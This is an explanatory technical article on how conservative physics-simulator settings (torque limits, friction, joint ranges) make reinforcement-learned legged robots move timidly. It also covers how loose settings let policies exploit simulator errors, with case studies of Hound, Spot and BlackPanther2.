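# Over-cautious robot behaviour caused by conservative simulator settings

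## How robots are trained in simulation, and why the simulator is made conservative

Reinforcement learning in a physics simulator is the usual way to teach a legged robot to walk, and a common way to teach a robot hand to hold and turn objects. A neural network controls a simulated copy of the robot, a program scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers then load the trained network onto the real robot.

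No simulator is exact, and training tends to find motions that score well only because of the simulator's errors. To prevent this, engineers use conservative settings, which are simulator or training settings made deliberately stricter or harsher than their best estimate of the real robot and its surroundings. Examples are weaker motors, a more slippery floor and stronger disturbances. These settings can also rule out motions that the real robot could perform, so it may shuffle when its motors are strong enough for it to run, or stop at a gap it could clear.

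Engineers accept an imperfect simulator because training takes so many attempts. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that a stable gait requires tens of millions of interactions, which would take months of continuous operation on a physical robot, with wear, falls and a person standing by to reset it. A simulator running on graphics processors can produce nearly a million state transitions per second, according to *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024).

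### The training loop

The neural network is called the policy. It maps sensor readings (joint angles, joint speeds, the tilt of the body, the speed the operator has commanded) to actions. In most work on four-legged robots an action is a target angle for each joint. A low-level PD controller turns each target into a torque:

τ = Kp · (a − θ) − Kd · ω

Here a is the target angle, θ the measured angle and ω the measured speed of the joint. Kp is the stiffness gain and Kd the damping gain. With a stiffness gain of 20 newton-metres per radian, a target half a radian ahead of a motionless joint produces a torque of 10 newton-metres. If the joint is already turning towards the target at 4 radians per second and the damping gain is 0.5, the torque drops to 8 newton-metres.

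Ha and colleagues point out that the joint does not normally reach its target. The target acts like the far end of a stretched spring, and moving it further away makes the joint pull harder. Limiting the target angles therefore also limits the force.

The policy typically runs at about 50 steps per second and the PD controller at 1,000, so one action governs twenty torque updates. The simulator applies the torques, computes the contact forces under the feet or fingers, and advances the robot's state by a small time step. A reward function then scores the step. It is usually a weighted sum, with credit for matching the commanded speed and deductions for large torques, jerky actions or a swaying body. The total over an episode is the return, and training looks for the policy π with the highest average return:

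J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ]

In this formula, s is the state, a the action, r the reward, T the last step of the episode, and E an average over many episodes. The training algorithm tries random variations on the policy's current actions and makes those that led to better returns more likely. It learns only from these returns, so the risk of breaking a gearbox affects training only if some term in the simulator or the reward represents gearboxes.

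### Exploits and the reality gap

A humanoid model that many researchers use in the MuJoCo simulator provides a standard example of what can go wrong. Ha and colleagues report that when the model is rewarded simply for moving forward, its joints often flip back and forth at high frequency and its body glides along. The glide is an exploit, a motion that earns reward in simulation but that a real robot cannot perform, because it relies on an error in the simulator.

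The reality gap is the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on the real robot. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, trace it to dozens of mismatches. In most simulators, a motor delivers the commanded torque almost at once, while a real motor lags. Battery voltage drops under load, which lowers the maximum torque. Firmware filters commands in ways the manufacturer does not disclose. Simulated feet and fingers touch the world at idealised points, with simplified friction. For walking robots, *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) names actuator dynamics and communication delays as the main reasons policies fail to transfer, and adds that errors in ground contact also hinder transfer significantly.

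Random errors would be less of a problem if training did not select among them. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, called the effect simulation optimisation bias and proved that it always points the same way. They considered a policy with weights θ that trains on n simulated worlds, each with its own randomly drawn physical parameters ξ. The bias is

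b = E[ max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max over θ of E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0

where J(θ, ξ) is the return in one world and Ĵₙ is the average over the n sampled worlds. In words, the best score found in training is, on average, at least as high as the best score any policy can really earn over the full range of worlds. A toy case shows why. Suppose two gaits are each truly worth 10, and the simulator misjudges each of them by +2 or −2 with even odds. The better-looking gait scores 12 three times out of four and 8 otherwise, an average of 11. The simulator is fair to each gait taken singly, and the extra point comes entirely from picking the winner.

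The expected score of the best-scoring policy cannot rise as the number of sampled worlds grows, which is one argument for training on many worlds. The proof assumes that the real robot resembles a draw from the same range. It does not cover errors shared by every sampled world, such as motors without any lag.

Learned simulators, in which a neural network trained on recordings predicts the robot's next state, are subject to the same selection. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined several for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The recordings contained 10,000 rows of walking and no falls. In the networks' predictions, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes when run in physics.

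### The settings engineers tighten

A real electric motor delivers less torque the faster it turns. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns that a policy trained in a simulator with full standstill torque at every speed can learn to command motions the motor cannot deliver. Copying the motor's measured limit (the torque–speed envelope) into the simulator makes the simulator more accurate. The setting becomes conservative when an engineer caps the simulated motor below that limit, for instance to allow for a hot motor or a half-empty battery.

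Engineers also restrict the robot's actions. They narrow the range of target angles, apply a low-pass filter to weaken fast changes in the targets, or deduct reward when an action differs much from the previous one. Any of these would hinder the humanoid's glide, which depends on joints reversing at high frequency, and may also hinder a fast push-off.

Engineers usually make simulated contact worse than they expect it to be in reality. They set friction lower than that of the real floor, make impacts harder, and penalise forceful footfalls more heavily. In domain randomisation, they train a single policy across many simulated worlds whose masses, friction, delays and other properties are drawn at random. Wider ranges expose the policy to more kinds of difficulties, and Lee notes that this can make it cautious even on the nominal robot.

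Making a simulator deliberately unreliable is an old idea. Jakobi's *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997) set out conditions under which controllers evolved in simulation would work on real robots. His technique added heavy noise to the badly modelled parts of the simulation so that controllers could not evolve to rely on them. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux objected in *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing what to make noisy or by how much, and that this choice is hard for legged robots. Engineers today face much the same problem when deciding how far to lower a friction coefficient.

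### Two overlapping sets of motions

A motion that is possible in the simulator but not on the real robot is an exploit if it earns reward. A lost skill is any motion that the real robot could perform but the trained policy does not, because of the training settings. Lost skills include motions that a training setting made impossible in the simulator, as well as motions that remained possible there but that the settings kept the policy from using.

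Mouret and colleagues compared the gaits that worked in simulation with those that worked on a real robot, a small quadruped with eight motors. Two parameters determined its whole gait, so the researchers could map nearly every possible gait with 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one apparently had a single important peak. The regions of good gaits overlapped only in one small zone. The best gait that evolutionary search found in simulation covered 1,294 mm in ten seconds of simulated time, averaged over ten runs, but only 411 mm on the robot.

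Tightening a setting shrinks the simulator's set, at least roughly. The best return attainable inside a smaller set can never exceed the best return attainable inside the larger set that contains it. The return on the real robot can still go up, because a different motion wins. Three invented gaits are enough to show both effects:

| Simulator | Gaits still possible | Winner | Return in simulation | Return on the robot |
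|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | glide, run, shuffle | glide | 10 | 0 |
| Tightened | run, shuffle | run | 8 | 7 |
| Tightened further | shuffle | shuffle | 4 | 4 |

The simulated return falls at each step, while the real return rises from 0 to 7 and then drops to 4. The difference between them shrinks from 10 to 1 to 0. Aljalbout and colleagues define the goal of transfer as making this difference small. Taken literally, this means the shuffle scores better than the run, and a robot that stands still in both simulation and reality would get a perfect score.

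The quadruped experiment shows both the benefit and the drawback of restriction. Mouret and colleagues used about ten trials on the robot to estimate which simulated gaits they could trust, then searched for gaits that were both fast and trustworthy. On the robot, these gaits outperformed those from every other method they compared, but fell short of the best real gait, which covered about 1,500 mm.

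The same manoeuvre can be an exploit of simulator errors or a real skill, depending on how it is trained. *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025) describes a backflip learned in a simulator that modelled the robot as a single rigid body. On a real Unitree Go1, a small quadruped, the robot under-rotated and landed on its back because extending its legs raised its inertia, an effect the simple model left out. After further training with full-body dynamics, delays and realistic motors, the Go1 completed the flip in nine of ten consecutive trials. A rule against backflips would have prevented the exploit, but it would also have kept the robot from learning the flip that worked.

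The sets are a simplification. Lower friction, for example, rules out hard push-offs but makes some slides easier, so a harsher simulator does not always allow a strictly smaller set of behaviours. The sets still help explain why lost skills are harder to notice than exploits, since engineers can see the real robot fall over but cannot find a lost skill in its logs. In *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026), Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues proved a related result for decision systems in general. If reality has changed only for an action that the current policy never takes, data gathered under that policy cannot reveal the change. Their example is a shop that sells out and so never learns whether it could have sold a larger order. Similarly, a robot that never jumps gathers no data on whether jumping would work.

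### Three ways a setting makes a robot timid

A simulator setting can make a motion impossible. To raise its body 0.3 m in a jump, a robot needs an upward speed of about 2.4 m/s at take-off, whatever it weighs. If the simulated torque cap limits take-off speed to 2 m/s, no policy can make the jump in that simulator, even with longer training or a larger reward.

A setting can also leave a motion possible but make it a worse choice than the alternative. Suppose the reward is 10 for a successful jump, −20 for a failed one, and 4 for walking around the obstacle. Jumping is the better choice only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time. On a realistic floor, the simulated robot might land 90% of its jumps, so the policy learns to jump. If a slipperier floor cuts that to 75%, the policy learns to walk around, even though the real robot would still land 90%.

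The reward function, as well as the simulated physics, can affect how cautiously a robot moves. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concluded that rewarding a robot too strongly for resembling recorded motion would probably make its running more conservative and prevent high-amplitude movements. The study did not measure this effect on running, but its jumping policy, which relied on task rewards alone, reached an estimated success rate of 83%.

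Training may also fail to find a motion that is possible and worthwhile. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that realistic limits cause this failure in large humanoids. Early in training, the policy's targets are close to random. On a light robot, these targets produce a stutter that develops into quick little steps and then walking. A heavy robot needs a higher stiffness gain to hold itself up. By their scaling argument, enlarging a robot by a factor c multiplies the gain it needs by c⁴ but the torque its motors can supply by only c³. A robot twice the size therefore has half as much torque relative to its gain, and random targets soon drive its motors to their limits, where further variation in the targets has little effect.

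To address this, the researchers first trained a policy for the Apollo humanoid in an idealised simulator with a low gain and no joint friction, delay, torque limit or speed limit. They then trained a second policy to imitate the resulting motion in a carefully validated simulator, and ran it on the robot without further training. The paper reports no matching training run with strict limits from the start, so it supports the claim that strict limits reduce skill but does not measure by how much.

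### What timidity looks like

On a legged robot, the mildest symptom is dragged feet. The soles skim or scrape the floor, and the toes catch on small edges. Dragging is common enough that designers often add a reward for the time each foot spends in the air, as Ha and colleagues note. The robot often takes short steps too, moving its legs quickly but covering little ground, with its body close above its feet. At higher commanded speeds, the gait also lacks a flight phase, the part of a stride when no foot touches the ground. A robot that always keeps a foot down has to gain speed in other ways, and it usually fails.

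Standing still is the most extreme form of over-caution, and it can't be detected by counting falls. One policy in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* never fell, but it missed its commanded speed by 0.80 m/s because it did not walk. A robot can also refuse only to jump. It walks normally up to a gap or a box, then stops at the edge or turns along it.

Robot hands grip objects much harder than their weight and surface require. The joints in both hands and legs are stiff and barely give when pushed, so landings jolt the body and fingers shove objects instead of moving with them.

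None of these behaviours is a fault in itself. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a study of humanoid walking learned from human motion, the policy used a flat, shuffling gait at low speeds and changed to a gait with a clear heel-strike and toe-off as the commanded speed rose. Whether a shuffle is a symptom of over-caution therefore depends on the speed the operator asked for. Slowness can also be deliberate, since a slow robot is less sensitive to delays and modelling errors. Aljalbout and colleagues list limiting speed and avoiding aggressive manoeuvres among the practical ways to get a policy working on hardware. He and Xu (2026) argue in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* that training against worst-case conditions is worthwhile when engineers do not know what the robot will meet and a failure would be expensive, but that elsewhere it reduces performance needlessly.

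## Torque, speed and joint limits set too tight

URDF, a common file format for describing a robot to a simulator, gives each joint one torque limit and one speed limit, but a real motor can produce less torque as it turns faster. A constant torque limit can therefore be too low at some joint speeds and too high at others.

### Deriving the torque–speed envelope

Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, worked out the limit for KAIST Hound, a 45 kg four-legged robot that the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology built for running. They started from the voltage across the motor. Part of that voltage drives current through the resistance of the windings, and the current produces torque. The rest has to overcome the back-EMF, a voltage that a spinning motor generates against its own supply. If the current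 changes slowly, the two parts add up to

V = (R / K_t) · τ + ω / K_v

where τ is the motor's torque, ω its speed, R the winding resistance, K_t the torque per ampere and K_v the speed per volt. The battery supplies at most V_bus, so a motor that is driving a load forwards obeys

τ ≤ (K_t / R) · (V_bus − ω / K_v)

At a standstill, the full bus voltage is available to drive current. The available torque falls linearly with speed, reaching zero at the no-load speed, ω₀ = K_v · V_bus.

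On its own, this formula would allow very large torques at low speed. Two other effects prevent them. The motor's iron core saturates, so extra current yields less and less extra torque, and the heat can burn out the windings. Shin and colleagues therefore cap the torque at a peak value, τ_peak, the point at which it has fallen 20% short of a straight-line relation with current. The resulting envelope has a flat top and then a slope:

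- τ_max(ω) = τ_peak, up to a corner speed ω_c
- τ_max(ω) = τ_peak · (ω₀ − ω) / (ω₀ − ω_c), between ω_c and ω₀
- τ_max(ω) = 0, above ω₀

The torque limit falls with speed only when the motor is driving. When the motor brakes, the back-EMF helps it, so it can hold high torque at speeds where it could no longer push. At 6.5 m/s, Hound's knee motor braked early in each footfall with torques that followed this wider limit. If a simulator also lowers the limit with speed during braking, the simulated robot will be worse at absorbing landings than the real one.

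The envelope applies to the motor rather than the joint, so the gearbox complicates the limits. On Hound, turning the hip also turns part of the knee's gearing, so the knee motor's speed depends on both joints, which a fixed limit on the knee joint cannot capture. The researchers' simulator converts the PD controller's joint torques to motor torques, clips any that fall outside the envelope, and converts the results back to joint torques.

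### How a constant limit errs in both directions

*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (Miller, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the knee of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, can deliver 97 Nm in one direction at speeds up to 9.48 rad/s. Above that speed, the estimated limit falls by about 6.2 Nm for each extra radian per second, reaching zero at 25.03 rad/s. The table compares this speed-dependent limit with two constant limits: the peak torque, and the highest torque the knee can deliver at every speed up to 20 rad/s. The table omits a further limit that depends on the knee's angle.

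| Knee speed (rad/s) | Fitted limit (Nm) | Error of a constant 97 Nm | Error of a constant 31 Nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | none | 66 Nm too low |
| 9.48 | 97 | none | 66 Nm too low |
| 15 | 63 | 34 Nm too high | 32 Nm too low |
| 20 | 31 | 66 Nm too high | none |
| 25 | 0 | 97 Nm too high | 31 Nm too high |

At 20 rad/s, a limit of 97 Nm is three times what the motor can deliver, so a policy can earn reward in simulation by swinging the robot's legs with torque the real motor can't produce. A 31 Nm limit prevents this up to 20 rad/s, but it removes two-thirds of the torque available at low speeds, which the robot needs to rise from a crouch. The 97 Nm limit also overstates mechanical power, which is torque times speed. The fitted envelope allows at most about 980 W, at 12.5 rad/s, while a rectangle with its corner at 97 Nm and 25.03 rad/s allows more than 2,400 W.

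Even on an accurate envelope, a safety margin can also remove more torque than its size suggests. Suppose an engineer allows for a battery at 90% of its normal voltage. By the formula above, the no-load speed of Spot's knee drops to 22.5 rad/s, and the sloped part of the envelope shifts towards lower speeds without getting steeper. The available torque doesn't change below 7 rad/s, but it falls by a quarter at 15 rad/s and by half at 20 rad/s, so the margin mainly restricts running. Lowering the peak torque instead mainly restricts slow, forceful movements, such as jumping from a crouch, and doesn't affect the fastest ones.

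### What lost force does to a jump

The effect on jumping follows from an energy balance. Suppose a robot pushes on the ground with a constant force F while its body rises through a distance d. Its weight mg acts against the push, so the net work is (F − mg) · d. That work carries the body to a height h above the take-off point, where it equals mgh. Hence

h = d · (F/mg − 1)

With a push distance of 0.2 m, a robot that pushes with a force of 2.5 body weights jumps 0.30 m. Cutting the force by one-fifth, to 2.0 body weights, lowers the jump by one-third, to 0.20 m, because only the force in excess of the robot's weight lifts it. Weaker robots lose proportionally more height. The same one-fifth cut, from 1.5 to 1.2 body weights, lowers the jump from 0.10 m to 0.04 m.

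A constant torque limit chosen for high joint speeds can prevent the robot from jumping at all. If 97 Nm at the knee produces 2.5 body weights of force in a crouch, then 31 Nm produces 0.8, and the robot cannot stand up from that crouch. A policy trained under such a limit has to keep the robot's legs straighter, which reduces the knee torque needed to support the body but also shortens the distance over which the legs can push.

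The generous limit does its damage at the other end of the push. For a leg with two links of length l and an angle φ between them at the knee, a body rising at speed v needs a knee speed of

ω = v / (l · cos(φ/2))

A 0.30 m jump requires a takeoff speed of 2.4 m/s. With 0.3 m links and the knee opened to 120°, the knee must turn at 16 rad/s to reach that speed, and Spot's fitted envelope allows 56 Nm there. A simulator with a constant 97 Nm limit overstates the available torque by about 70%, so a policy may learn a jump that needs more torque in the last push than the real leg can supply.

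In *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications*, Huang, Dong and Zhao (2026) mounted a real two-joint leg on a vertical guide, with a bench load of 5.5 kg, and varied the torque they commanded from a commercial actuator. The leg did not jump at 15 Nm. Its hip rose 0.490 m at 20 Nm, 0.615 m at 30 Nm and 0.750 m at 40 Nm.

These figures include how far the leg stretches before the foot leaves the ground, which was 0.343 m with a different actuator on the same bench. If the commercial actuator stretched the leg about as far, the rise after take-off was roughly 0.15, 0.27 and 0.41 m. On that assumption, cutting the torque by a quarter, from 40 to 30 Nm, reduced the airborne height by a third, which is close to what the simple formula predicts.

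Huang and colleagues also simulated the Unitree G1, a humanoid, and recorded the torques and speeds at its knees and hips. Torque peaked at 103 Nm in fast walking, 109 Nm in climbing stairs and 139 Nm in jumping. A limit of 110 Nm would not have affected walking or climbing, but it would have cut the peak torque in jumping by about a fifth. An engineer who chose the limit by watching the robot walk and climb would not notice this loss.

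### What lost force does to a stride

Averaged over a steady gait, the ground has to carry the robot's weight. Any time spent in the air therefore requires more than one body weight of force while the feet are down. In running, the force during each contact rises and falls roughly like half a sine wave. If its peak is k body weights, its average over the contact is 2k/π. Let β be the fraction of the time for which the feet are on the ground. The average over the whole gait must equal one body weight, so

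β · 2k/π = 1, which gives β = π/(2k)

A robot whose torque limit caps the force at three body weights must keep its feet on the ground at least 52% of the time. At two body weights the figure is 79%, and at π/2 (about 1.57) it reaches 100%, so no flight phase is possible at or below that limit.

The threshold depends on the assumed shape of the force over the contact. A half-sine is the better guide because legs load and unload gradually. If a leg could hold its maximum force through the whole contact, any force above one body weight could lift it off the ground.

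Running faster makes the problem worse, because a foot on the ground moves backwards relative to the body at the running speed. At 6 m/s, a straight 0.5 m leg has to sweep back at about 12 rad/s. On a torque-speed envelope like that of Spot's knee, this is already above the speed where available torque starts to fall, so the robot has less torque just as its ground contacts get shorter and it needs more force from each one. If the simulated limit is below the real envelope, the policy reaches this point at a lower running speed than the real robot would, and it has to take short, quick steps with at least one foot always on the ground.

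### A tighter limit that made Hound faster

Shin and colleagues compared two policies for Hound, one trained inside the envelope and one trained without it. Both reached 6.5 m/s in simulation. They then ran the policy trained without the envelope in a simulator that enforced it. The robot accelerated at 1 m/s² to each target speed, and they averaged the reward over three seconds once its speed had settled. The reward did not change below 3 m/s, because all the torques already lay inside the envelope. It began to drop at about 4 m/s, and the loss grew with speed.

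On a real treadmill, the researchers raised the speed in steps of 0.5 m/s and counted a step as passed if the robot kept up for ten seconds. The policy trained inside the envelope reached 6.5 m/s, while the one trained without it reached 4.5 m/s and fell at 5 m/s. Leaving out the envelope lowered the top speed more than either of two other changes tested in the same way. The robot reached 5.5 m/s with its original heavier feet and 6.0 m/s without a reward for a symmetrical gait.

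The envelope also explains part of the gait reward's effect. Without the reward, the policy put more of the load on one side, and the most heavily loaded motor limited the whole robot's speed.

The stricter limit made the robot faster because it ruled out only speeds that the real robot could not reach. The policy trained without the envelope had learned to run with torques that the real motors could not deliver. As speed rose, its reward on the treadmill fell further below its reward in simulation, whereas for the policy trained with the envelope the difference stopped growing at 3.5 m/s. The envelope matched the real motor, so it was not a conservative setting.

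The envelope also changed the torques that the policy requested. Because the simulator clips torque at the limit, requesting more produces no extra force. But an excessive request usually involves an abrupt change in the target angle, which the reward function penalised. The policy therefore learned to request torques inside the envelope. Across four training runs with different random seeds, the share of torque requests outside the limit settled at a lower level than in training without clipping.

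On an outdoor running track, Hound reached 5.9 m/s and completed 100 m in all nine attempts. *Robo-dog named “HOUND” sets 100-metre robot sprint record* (Guinness World Records, 2023) lists Hound's time of 19.87 seconds from a standing start as the fastest by a four-legged robot up to then. A journal version of the study appeared in 2025.

### Fitting the envelope from the robot's own movement

The limits for Hound came from the motor's specification sheet. Spot's limits were harder to determine because its knee works through a lead screw and the researchers wanted to avoid taking the robot apart. Miller and colleagues instead searched for the limits that made simulated movement resemble recorded movement.

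The researchers first trained a policy with default simulator values and ran it on the robot. The robot followed four command sequences, five times each: running at 4 m/s, moving at moderate speed in each direction, randomly changing commands, and commands from a human operator. They recorded joint angles, joint speeds and the policy's actions. They then ran the same policy and commands in simulation and scored how much the two sets of data differed.

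The researchers compared the distributions of data from the two runs, because a moment-by-moment comparison would not have worked. Small errors accumulate until the runs drift apart, and the simulation could not start in exactly the robot's state because Spot's sensors do not measure everything, such as its body height. One of their measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the least average movement needed to turn one set of data points into the other. In one dimension, with equally many points in each set, it can be calculated by sorting both sets, pairing the values in order and averaging the differences within the pairs. If the robot's knee speeds were 2, 4 and 9 rad/s and the simulated ones were 10, 3 and 5 rad/s, each sorted pair would differ by 1 rad/s, so the distance would be 1 rad/s. The order in which the speeds occurred does not affect the result. The other measure, maximum mean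 discrepancy, transforms both sets of data into a space with more dimensions and compares their averages there.

The search adjusted eight numbers. Six set the shape of the knee's envelope, and the other two set friction at the hips and at the knees. The CMA-ES algorithm tried ten combinations at a time, shifted the next ten towards those that scored best, and repeated this 100 times. The researchers then trained a new policy with the fitted values and minor changes to the reward weights, and needed only one round of fitting and retraining.

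The new policy sustained 5.2 m/s on a running track, with a flight phase. The baseline policy, trained without the fitted model, sustained about 3.7 m/s, and its gaits with a flight phase failed on the robot. Spot's standard controller reaches 1.6 m/s. The RAI Institute, where the researchers work, had announced the 5.2 m/s result in its February 2025 video *Spot Speeds Up*.

The 1.5 m/s gain cannot be attributed to the torque limits alone, because the friction values changed too, to 0.18 Nm at the knees and 0.008 Nm at the hips, and Miller and colleagues also credit their model of sensor noise. They do not state which limits the baseline policy trained under, so the comparison cannot show whether the fitted limits were tighter or looser than the old ones. In early tests, however, the robot produced less torque and swung its legs more slowly than expected, which suggests that the original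 simulator overestimated its torque and leg speed.

The search started from a torque envelope that was too tight, which allowed 70 Nm at a standstill and fell linearly to zero at 20 rad/s. At 10 rad/s this envelope allows 35 Nm, while the fitted one allows 94 Nm. A policy trained within the initial envelope could not have used more than half the real torque at that speed. Fitting the envelope to data widened it, which a procedure designed only to catch exploits would not have done.

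Recorded movement can show a joint's limits only where the robot comes near them. Slow walking would not show how much torque the knee can produce at 20 rad/s, which is why the 4 m/s sprint in the command sequences matters. The fitted model also left out limits on how Spot distributes electrical power among its joints, and both policies had trouble pulling the leg forward quickly enough at high speed.

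A poor actuator model can also make a robot walk timidly, even when no torque limit is too low. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained two policies for a four-legged robot weighing over 300 kg. One was trained with a stiff PD controller in place of the slow hydraulics, and the other with an actuator model fitted to 20 seconds of data from the robot. Both followed commands up to 1 m/s on a flat floor. The first policy lifted the feet only slightly and had trouble on uneven surfaces, while the second lifted them high enough to walk steadily. The paper describes this difference but gives no measured foot heights. An engineer who sees low steps should therefore check how quickly and how stiffly the simulated joints respond before loosening the torque limits.

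### A finer motor model and higher speeds

The straight slope in the envelope is an approximation, and a poor one at very high speeds. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the slope for BlackPanther2, a 36.5 kg four-legged robot built for sprinting.

Engineers describe the voltage in a brushless motor as two components at right angles, which turn with the rotor. The q component drives the current that makes torque, and the d component points along the field of the magnets. BlackPanther2's motor controllers keep the d current at zero, and simpler models therefore take the d voltage to be zero too. In a turning motor under load, it isn't:

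- v_d = −N · ω · L_q · i_q
- v_q = R_s · i_q + N · ω · ψ_m
- τ = (3/2) · N · ψ_m · i_q

Here N is the number of pole pairs, L_q the inductance, R_s the resistance, i_q the torque-producing current and ψ_m the magnetic flux. The battery has to supply both components, and they combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

v_d² + v_q² ≤ (γ · V_bus / √3)²

The d voltage grows with both speed and torque. When it takes up 30% of the permitted voltage, 95% remains for the q component, but at 60% only 80% remains. The envelope therefore bends inwards at high speed and torque, where a sprinting robot needs it most. The researchers set the factor γ to 0.95, a small conservative margin. They also reduced the simulated torque at high currents to account for magnetic saturation, using measurements from the motor.

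To see how much this mattered, the researchers trained policies with different motor limits and tested them in a second simulator, MuJoCo, under realistic motor limits. They also varied how training chose the commanded speeds. One scheme drew them uniformly from the whole range. The other, adaptive command scheduling, kept each new command within 1 m/s of the robot's current speed, partly to avoid policies that respond to impossible commands by standing still. The top speeds in simulation were:

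| Motor limit during training | Commands drawn uniformly | Commands near the current speed |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangular | 9.4 m/s | 11.0 m/s |
| Simple motor model, without d voltage | not tested | 11.7 m/s |
| Full motor model | 11.0 m/s | 12.4 m/s |

Replacing the rectangle with the full model added 1.6 m/s under one scheme and 1.4 m/s under the other, so the benefit does not depend on how the commands were chosen during training. With adaptive scheduling, the simple model provided half of the gain. Each step down the right-hand column allows the motor less torque at high speed, and each step made the robot faster.

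The policies trained with the rectangle relied on torque that the realistic limits then clipped. The researchers measured the body's pitching and rolling by summing its squared rotation speed over the run. This sum was 21% greater with adaptive scheduling than with the full model, and 7% greater with the simple motor model than with the full model.

These comparisons come from simulation, with one top speed per policy and no figures for variation between training runs. The paper gives real-robot results only for the full method. With it, the robot reached 11.65 m/s outdoors on concrete, 94% of the best speed in simulation, and ran 100 m in 11.67 seconds. On a treadmill it reached 13.2 m/s, with safety tethers that the researchers say were slack at top speed and did not help it run.

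By the same measure, Hound kept 91% of its simulated speed outdoors. Two other learned controllers in the comparison by Tao and colleagues kept much less, with one falling from 5.7 to 3.9 m/s and the other from 6.7 to 4.1 m/s. The robots and running surfaces differed, so these figures are consistent with the argument for accurate limits but don't isolate the effect of those limits.

The 13.2 m/s speed record for four-legged robots appears to stand. The official 100-metre record had meanwhile passed from Hound to White Rhino, an earlier robot from the same Zhejiang University centre. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese quadruped robot sets 100m sprint Guinness World Record* (2025) gives White Rhino's time as 16.33 seconds.

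BlackPanther2 is no longer the fastest legged robot over 100 metres. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports that a humanoid ran the distance in 8.86 seconds in Beijing in August 2026, almost three seconds faster than BlackPanther2. The same month, the robot maker Unitree announced a humanoid with a top speed between BlackPanther2's outdoor and treadmill speeds, according to TechNode's *Unitree says its new humanoid reaches 12.66 m/s and jumps 2 meters* (2026).

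### Limits set below the motor's real ability

The running experiments show that limits set too loose cause harm. None of them trained a policy with a limit well below the robot's real one and then measured how much performance was lost. The evidence on overly tight limits consists of the arithmetic above, the jumping leg, and a few projects in which engineers deliberately tightened a limit.

Olsen and Alexis (2026), in *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, tightened the simulated motor limits for Olympus, a 14.5 kg jumping robot designed for Mars. One of its policies turns the body in mid-air by swinging the legs, so that the robot lands on its feet. Legs in free flight meet almost no resistance and can reach dangerous speeds. For this policy alone, Olsen and Alexis gave the simulated motors a lower no-load speed than the manufacturer's specification.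 They also added a rule that above a safe joint speed, the motors could only apply torque that slowed the joint.

The researchers also set the torque limit separately for each task. The limit was 10 Nm for walking and 12 Nm for turning in mid-air. For jumping, they allowed the motors' full torque, which was 18 Nm for the motors that swing the legs sideways and 24.8 Nm for those that extend them. With full torque, the jumping policies reached 3.1 m upwards and 3.9 m forwards in simulated Martian gravity. If the walking limit had applied to jumping, the legs would have had only 40% of their full extension torque.

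A 90° roll took 0.96 seconds in simulation but 2.6 seconds on the real robot, which hung on a rotating rod on a floating platform. Olsen and Alexis attribute the difference to a filter used to slow the leg movements because the platform was unstable, and simulations with equivalent filtering gave similar times. The lowered no-load speed is unlikely to explain the difference, since the simulated robot had trained under the same restriction. However, they did not train a policy with the true no-load speed for comparison, so the effect of lowering it is unknown.

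The formula for their motor limit depends only on the joint's speed, not the direction of the torque, so it excludes some braking torque that Shin and colleagues' model would allow. This may matter little for turning in mid-air. But during a landing, when the legs have to absorb the fall, it makes the simulated robot weaker than the real one, even if every number in the specification is correct.

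Tightening the limits on one joint can also restrict others. In simulations without an accurate envelope, Tao and colleagues found that relaxing the limits on BlackPanther2's hips improved the working conditions of its knees. In the outdoor sprint, the hind-leg hip motors ran close to their physical limits. An extra margin on those motors would probably have slowed the whole robot, however much torque the knees had in reserve.

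### Narrowed joint ranges

Engineers sometimes narrow the range of joint angles to keep a robot from hitting its mechanical stops or itself. This shortens the push distance d in a jump, and jump height is proportional to d. The earlier leg with 0.3 m links has a length of 2l · sin(φ/2), so opening the knee from 60° to 120° raises the body by 0.22 m. If a joint limit stops the crouch at 90°, the push is only 0.095 m long. With a constant push of 2.5 body weights, the jump shrinks from 0.33 m to 0.14 m. The shallower crouch gives the knee better leverage, which would recover some of the lost height.

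Experiments on this are scarce. Olsen and Alexis provide one case, though they were not testing joint limits. When they mounted Olympus to turn in pitch, the platform blocked its legs, so they trained a policy that could move the hips by only 5° either way. A 90° turn in pitch took 4.2 seconds on the robot, 3.9 times as long as with the unrestricted policy in simulation. For roll and yaw, where the hips were free, the real turns took 2.7 times as long as in simulation. The extra slowdown in pitch is consistent with the narrower hip range, but the mounting also differed between the axes, and they did not run the unrestricted policy in pitch on the robot.

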